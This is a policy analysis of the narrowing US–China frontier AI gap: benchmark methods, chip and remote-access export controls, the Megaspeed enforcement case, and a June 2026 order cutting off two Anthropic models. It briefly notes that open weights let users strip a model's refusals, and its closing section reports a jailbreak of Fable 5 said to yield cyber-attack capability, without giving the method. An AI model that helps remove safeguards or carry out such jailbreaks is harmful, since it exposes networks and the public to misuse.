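# Governing AI as Chinese and American Developers Approach Parity

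## How AI capability spreads and how the U.S.–China gap is measured

Developers in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. American developers have led since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and American policy towards China has relied on that lead. At the time, some experts put the lead at three years or more, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). Until July 2026, estimates of six to 12 months reassured policymakers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). New Chinese models that month made the lead look more like weeks, though by some measures it was still about half a year. The size of the gap matters because rules that work by keeping a rival behind achieve little once the rival has caught up.

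An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights on their own or partners' servers and sell access to the answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three of the leading Chinese developers, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Training a model and serving its users both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

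An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, administers U.S. export controls.

### The routes by which capability spreads

Export licensing suits chips better than it suits the other routes by which AI capability spreads, because a chip is a physical object with a maker, a buyer and a customs declaration. More advanced chips let a developer train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers. BIS sets performance thresholds, and sellers need a licence to ship chips above them to China, though smugglers evade the rule.

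Chinese developers can use controlled chips without bringing them into China by renting compute abroad. A developer can lease processors in a Malaysian data centre, for example, send its training data there and bring home the finished weights. A licence requirement on chip sales to China does not cover such rentals. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at them and uses a licence requirement to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

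Methods spread through published research when engineers read how another team structured a neural network or trained it to reason, then reproduce the method themselves. American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public, so what spreads this way depends mainly on what developers choose to keep secret.

Researchers who change jobs or countries take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Visa policy and employment contracts affect this movement of knowledge, as does the "deemed export" rule, which generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, according to Caixin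 Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its whole capability at once. They can run the model privately, adapt it and remove its refusals of harmful requests. A government can require a licence before release, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Much of this capability now spreads from China to other countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A government that wants to reduce their use at home has to regulate the companies that use them.

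In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. No chips or weight files are transferred. American law does not ban the technique as such. The barriers come mostly from the stronger developer, through terms of service that forbid using outputs to build a competitor and technical measures that detect and block accounts used for distillation.

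Stealing weights or trade secrets gives the thief a developer's original work, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. Developers try to prevent theft through their own security, and governments can prosecute it afterward under criminal law.

Export rules cannot directly restrict the remaining route, independent invention. Chip controls can slow it by limiting how many experiments developers can run, but they also give developers a reason to use computing power more efficiently. After U.S. agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that analysts did not think copying was the only explanation for the companies' progress and pointed to efficiency.

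These routes can substitute for one another. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes how distillation could undercut chip controls, because a developer short of processors can draw on a rival's finished model. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each route contributes, so the effect of closing any one of them is hard to predict.

### What parity means

Parity means that the best U.S. and Chinese models perform about equally on a given capability. It is specific to each capability because two models can be equally good at writing web pages but far apart at finding software flaws.

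*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways of measuring the gap as a delay. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Almost every published figure looks backward, because looking forward requires a forecast. The two can differ widely. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models were about six months behind in July 2026 looking backward. Looking forward, they were projected to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model for selected organisations only in April 2026.

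### Gaps as a percentage of a score

The AI Index gives the best-known percentage for the U.S.–China gap. According to Caixin Global, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and led Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, by 2.7%. The points come from a user-preference ranking, in which visitors to a website type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

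The American model's lead of 2.7% is about 40 points here. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, users would pick the American model roughly 56 times in 100, so the two are close. The percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would turn the same 40-point lead into 1.6% without changing any votes.

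Votes also reflect what a person can judge in a short exchange, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long programming job or break into a network. The gap has not narrowed steadily either. It was wider in March 2026, when Stanford described it as "effectively closed", than in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from the AI safety research programme SPAR, put the U.S.–China gap in March 2026 at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric.

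### Gaps in months

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single index. It uses a statistical model to estimate each test's difficulty, how sharply the test separates strong AI models from weak ones, and the capability score that best explains each AI model's results. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In data through December 2025, Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

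Two models released ten days apart in December 2025 show how a small difference in score can mean a long delay. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 on the index, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, less than 5% lower. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached about 144.6 in March 2025, which puts the Chinese model about eight months behind. The margin of error on DeepSeek-V3.2's score runs from 141 to 147, which corresponds to a delay of between about five and nearly twelve months.

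The U.S. government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version of the same idea, which it borrows from school examinations. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits these values to the results, giving equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). It then compares the dates at which American and Chinese models reached a given level. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and placed it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results placed it about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The percentages of tasks solved show how both results are possible.

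| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
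| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 88 on the first six tests, and Opus 4.6 averages 87. On the last three, which do not appear in DeepSeek's report, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41 and Opus 4.6 averages 56. Mathematics tests on which all the models score above 90 leave little room to show a difference. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are also private, which makes it harder to train models for them. Opus 4.6 leads by 199 points on CAISI's combined scale, which means it has about a 75% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

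The measured gap can depend more on the choice of index than on anything else. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts the same DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. scaling01 found a similar discrepancy for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on Epoch's. scaling01 also notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index's weight.

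The measured gap also depends on timing, because it grows each month that the trailing country releases nothing and drops when it releases a new model. The Decoder took CAISI's spring chart as evidence of a widening gap. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

### What the figures leave out

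SPAR compared 194 pairs of results and found that developers' self-reported scores for their models were, on average, 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones. It found no significant difference in this inflation between American and Chinese developers, so comparisons between the two countries are most distorted when they use self-reported scores for one and independent scores for the other.

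Measurements of the gap omit unreleased models or include them late. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced, so any lag measured from the announcement is at least six weeks too short. Chinese developers could also hold back their best models, but those who have done so for safety or legal reasons have mostly been American.

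Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries could have equally good models, but one could put far more copies to work in its economy or laboratories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the lasting American advantage was total compute, and expected Chinese models to match American ones that same year. Epoch AI's figures do not support the forecast, but the argument about compute does not depend on it. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

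An overall average can hide a smaller gap in a dangerous capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber, where it resembled Opus 4.6 from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a similar result using separate tests. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The cyber gap matters most to someone defending a hospital network, because it is the time they have before an attacker can download capabilities that only closed models had. But estimates of that gap are shaky. The strongest closed models had just made a large jump that no open model had yet matched. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview at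 57. CAISI's preliminary cyber estimate for Kimi K3 also rests on that one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide.

Finally, a month now represents more progress than it used to, or as thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3*, "The months are denser now." Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. It also found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so a seven-month delay equalled about eight points. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average, but Epoch AI puts that gap at eight points as well, so the delay got shorter while the difference in ability stayed about the same. The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, which overlaps heavily with comparing Chinese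 models with American ones but is not quite the same.

### Estimates from October to December 2026

The newest score-based figures show the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported. The gap was about 3% by early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, said China was two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, was more cautious and named demanding reasoning and tool use as weak points, which is close to what CAISI's table shows. The Bloomberg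 figures are percentages of a score and have the same weakness as Stanford's, so their direction is more informative than their size.

A model can also fall quickly in the rankings. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

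The signs that the gap is widening date from late November and concern unreleased models. The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. The new limits on rented compute could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A day after the report, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could be delayed by up to nine months.

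These are mostly forecasts, and the reports of delay rest on anonymous sources. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says its design matches models three or four times its size. The mechanism is still plausible, because if Moonshot ships equally good releases once a year instead of twice, its best public model will be up to six months older by the end of each cycle. October's 3% figure is compatible with November's delays because it describes models that developers trained before the new restrictions took hold.

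In a post of 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools. An American pause would let China catch up if most of its capability is homegrown, but would slow Chinese progress as well if most of it is derived. Even a careful measurement of today's gap in months cannot show which is the case.

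## Controls on selling and renting AI chips

Washington has tried harder to cut off Chinese AI developers' access to chips than to anything else they get from the United States. On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. For most of the time since, its default has been to refuse licences for the strongest chips.

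BIS grades chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both. A chipmaker therefore can't get under a TPP limit just by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision.

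### From the first controls to the H200

The 2022 rule's criteria also included how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection on two of its products and went on selling them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection speed criterion, which brought both chips under the controls. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

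In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under U.S. arms embargoes remained shut out. Nearly all other countries, including India, Switzerland and Malaysia, each got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also required licences for the weights of some closed models.

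Companies outside the embargoed countries could apply for their own allowance. The allowance let them buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, with a cap in each country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS set the caps one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Small orders needed no licence. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, about 1,700 H100s.

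Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The regulations stayed on the books for another 18 months. During that time it was unclear which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Meanwhile, the administration loosened controls on direct sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The conditions include checks on customers who use the chips remotely and a cap on shipments to China at 50% of the U.S. volume.

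Beijing then held up the purchases. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum of China specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that domestic chips could not yet do, but security hawks worried about deeper dependence on American technology.

### The November 2026 rule

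A Chinese developer that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could also rent chips, though it could not buy them freely. U.S. guidance restated the limit on buying in June 2026, and lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

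The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals by controlling the supply of chips. The bureau claims authority over advanced chips that contain or depend on American technology, wherever they are and even after their first sale. It now requires a licence to supply these chips for use in providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. A company is classified by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese.

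An amount is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than that to such companies. Under U.S. export law, a supplier that is aware this is highly probable counts as knowing it. BIS also presumes that the supplier knows if a foreign data centre cannot or will not disclose its ownership, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

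Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the threshold. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites on a common network that act as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Developers increasingly build this way. The largest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips, have outgrown single data centres, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

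The requirement also applies if the use changes. For example, an operator in Johor, Malaysia, might buy chips to serve European customers, lose those customers and offer the capacity to Alibaba. If the new use exceeds the threshold, the operator needs a licence even though the original sale was lawful. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case, so how strict the rule is will depend on those decisions.

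Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network, are exempt. The exemption will be hard to police because ByteDance can run a recommender or a language model on the same chips, and the operator has to know which one ByteDance is running.

A separate rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That exemption covers only the five-country rule, so an American cloud company abroad still has to watch how much it rents to Chinese customers.

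The rule also makes it harder to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS presumes that advanced chips from foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. Foundries now have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Without that change, a Chinese company could try to replace rented Nvidia chips with chips it designed itself and had made in a third country.

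BIS issued these controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. At the time, Treasury and Commerce were in a dispute over a company called Megaspeed.

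### The threshold in chips

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that the number is about 330 for Nvidia's newer and faster B200. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one recipient import each year without a licence, though that limit applied to shipments and this one applies to capacity in use.

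Frontier training clusters are far larger than the threshold. Meta's Prometheus has a million AI chips, according to *Meta Prometheus* (Schilling). SpaceXAI planned in September to add 660,000 chips by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). Even if every chip in Prometheus were only as fast as an H100, the threshold would be less than 0.1% of the cluster.

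A data centre just under the threshold, with 760 H100s, could still train a model that was near the frontier two years ago, but it would take about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That is about 3,700 hours on 760 chips. The same data centre could not train a 2026 frontier model quickly enough to be useful.

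The low threshold makes evasion through many small contracts less attractive. A developer that wanted 50,000 H100s without a licence would need more than 65 unlinked sites. The chips could run separate experiments or serve customers, but training one large model requires them to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them linked data centres.

The threshold will become stricter over time if BIS leaves it unchanged. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 per year since 2022. At that rate, 12,000,000 TPP as a share of world capacity will fall to about one eleventh of its current level in two years.

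### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. BIS had treated this kind of rental as outside its rules since 2009. But Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would break those rules.

Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed on site with Singapore's law enforcement. The Justice Department then took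 the lead with a criminal investigation.

Restrictions took much longer. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the same month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Later in November, Washington put seven firms on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with them (Goh, 2026, *US AI chip blacklist*).

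The suspected diversion remains unproven, but the case shows that enforcement can be slow. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting. Nvidia had stopped selling by mid-2025, but that does not affect chips already delivered. Officials can locate those only through inspections or if the chips report their location. Customs papers are not enough because they can be false, and Singapore has confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Even when officials have evidence, they may hesitate to act on it during trade talks with Beijing.

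The November rule addresses only part of this. Large rentals to Chinese companies now need a licence, so operators can no longer cite the 2009 opinion to defend them. But enforcement still depends on knowing who the real user is. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. With an intermediary like that, the name on the contract reveals little about who is using the chips. The duty to check ownership gives data centres a reason to ask, but BIS still has to catch those that don't check.

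### Bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress address the same weaknesses. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. The bill still matters despite the new rule because it would let the government control remote access directly, whereas BIS now works through the supply and transfer of chips. A statute is also harder to drop than a rule like the Diffusion Rule, which the administration abandoned four months after its publication without needing a vote.

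A Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them. Tracking would have helped with Megaspeed and could help check compliance with a future treaty. But location reports would not identify who is using a chip over the internet, so tracking does not replace checks on customers.

Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and would make the Netherlands, Japan and other allies restrict sales to China's chipmakers as tightly as Washington does. Licence review is aimed at the kind of discretion BIS has over the H200. In mid-November 2026, ABC News described all three Senate measures as proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

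### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The most specific evidence comes from Moonshot, which forecast that without overseas computing power, the time between its major releases would grow from six months to 12 or more, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times. Cornelißen writes that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027, and also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3.

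The forecast implies that about half of Moonshot's computing power is overseas, if each new model needs a fixed amount of computing and losing the overseas part doubles the development time. This estimate is rough, because a company short of chips would probably cut experiments or train a smaller model before accepting a year's delay.

The forecast comes from unnamed people and describes a complete loss of access. The rule does not require this, since Moonshot's suppliers can apply for licences and Moonshot can rent below the threshold. The 12-month figure therefore describes what could happen if enforcement works and BIS grants few licences.

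Lending figures also suggest that Chinese companies need foreign chips. Loans to data-centre companies in Asia and the Pacific grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, according to Bloomberg data in Faisal's article, as operators rushed to build capacity that Chinese companies could rent. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent in Johor if they could get enough equally good chips at home.

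The main evidence against the controls' effectiveness is that Chinese models went from years behind American ones to months behind while the controls were in force. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers could rent the controlled chips throughout that period and smugglers brought in others. Nobody has yet seen what strict controls do, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved with free access to Nvidia's best products.

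It is also unclear how well Chinese chips can replace restricted ones. James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt data centre entirely on domestic chips and switched on part of it. That figure measures electrical power, which is a poor guide to how much computation the site can do. Z.ai runs several clusters of 10,000 chips, at this site or elsewhere, while American developers are outgrowing single sites at ten times that size. Z.ai may also have to delay its next flagship model because of the new limits on rented compute, which suggests that its domestic chips are not yet a full replacement.

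### Costs and objections

Critics of the controls argue that they shift sales from American companies to Chinese competitors. A developer that cannot use Nvidia's chips will buy Chinese ones, and their makers can spend the revenue on better designs. Engineers also write software for the chips they have, which makes it harder for Nvidia to win them back later. Z.ai's data centre is the kind of project these critics would expect.

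Supporters reply that Beijing wants its own chip industry with or without American controls. Beijing slowed purchases of the H200 when Washington was ready to allow them, which is good evidence for this view. Critics can answer that the controls convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. Both can be true, in which case resuming sales would not restore China's old dependence on American chips, and the controls are most useful before Chinese manufacturers can match Nvidia in quality and volume.

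The lost sales may also be worth less than the Chinese orders, because other customers can use the chips. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have started approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. It also cites an index that shows the price of renting Nvidia's B300 falling a modest 7%, from $7.72 per hour at the end of October to $7.19 after the rule came out. The period is too short to show how much of the drop the rule caused.

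The rule harms partner countries that had little say in it. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister told operators to comply with the rule. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. Banks have reacted before BIS has decided on many licences. Faisal lists four loans worth $7.8 billion that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest is $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that could let lenders declare a default if the borrower breaks U.S. export rules. No cancellations were public by late November, but bankers in Singapore expected lending for AI chips in the region to slow by six to 12 months.

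This gives the controls more force than BIS's own inspectors could, because a bank that fears losing its money will ask who rents the servers. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected lenders to stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule at once. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under U.S. export rules, which gives governments that dislike such threats a reason to consider Chinese chips.

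China can also retaliate. It controls much of the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It suspended its export controls on them only until November 2026. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that each new control invites retaliation that hurts private firms and allies.

The two main American policies are also inconsistent. If American customers bought 200,000 H200s, the January rule would allow BIS to license up to 100,000 for China. That is more than 130 times the number that triggers a licence requirement when a data centre in Malaysia rents them to a Chinese company. Yet chips inside China are harder for American officials to inspect, and access to them can't be cut off by ending a rental contract. These are good reasons to prefer rentals to sales if the aim is to keep some control over how Chinese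 developers use American chips.

The harm to open research is mostly indirect. Few university groups use 760 H100s at once, so ordinary academic work falls below the threshold. But researchers around the world study and adapt the open-weight models that Moonshot and Z.ai publish. If the two companies release new models half as often, those researchers will have older models to work with.

### Chip controls at parity

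Once Chinese and American developers reach parity, chip controls can no longer keep the most capable AI models out of China, but they still affect how many copies Chinese companies can run.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4 builds on a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Stored at one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and usually comes in servers of eight, so one copy needs two servers, or 16 chips. The 760 chips at the threshold could hold 47 copies. GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, would need at least 40 chips per copy, so the same 760 chips could hold at most 19 copies. Each copy can answer many users at once, but a company serving millions of people needs far more than 760 chips.

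This matters more as people use models as agents that work for hours on a task. A country with ten times the computing power can have roughly ten times as many agents writing software, running experiments or searching for security flaws, even if each is no better than its foreign counterpart. Its developers can also try more ideas for the next model. Developers with less computing power have to choose between serving customers and training a successor. Chip controls could therefore reopen the gap between American and Chinese developers, which is in effect what Moonshot forecasts.

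These controls are much less useful against dangers that require only a few copies of a model. BIS justifies the November rule partly by the risk that advanced models will help to develop weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyber-espionage. A large espionage campaign might need thousands of agents, but a small team working on a weapon could need only a few servers, far below the threshold. Once a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model with such abilities, people outside China can also run it on their own chips, which restrictions on China's supply don't affect.

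## The June 2026 order that treated AI models as exports

Chip controls limit what a Chinese developer can train or run. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted who could use two finished American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the company's newest model for general use, and Mythos 5 was a counterpart available only to selected organisations.

### Eighteen days without the models

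Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms.

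The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had broken through Fable 5's safeguards and that the result could work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

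Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, so some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out.

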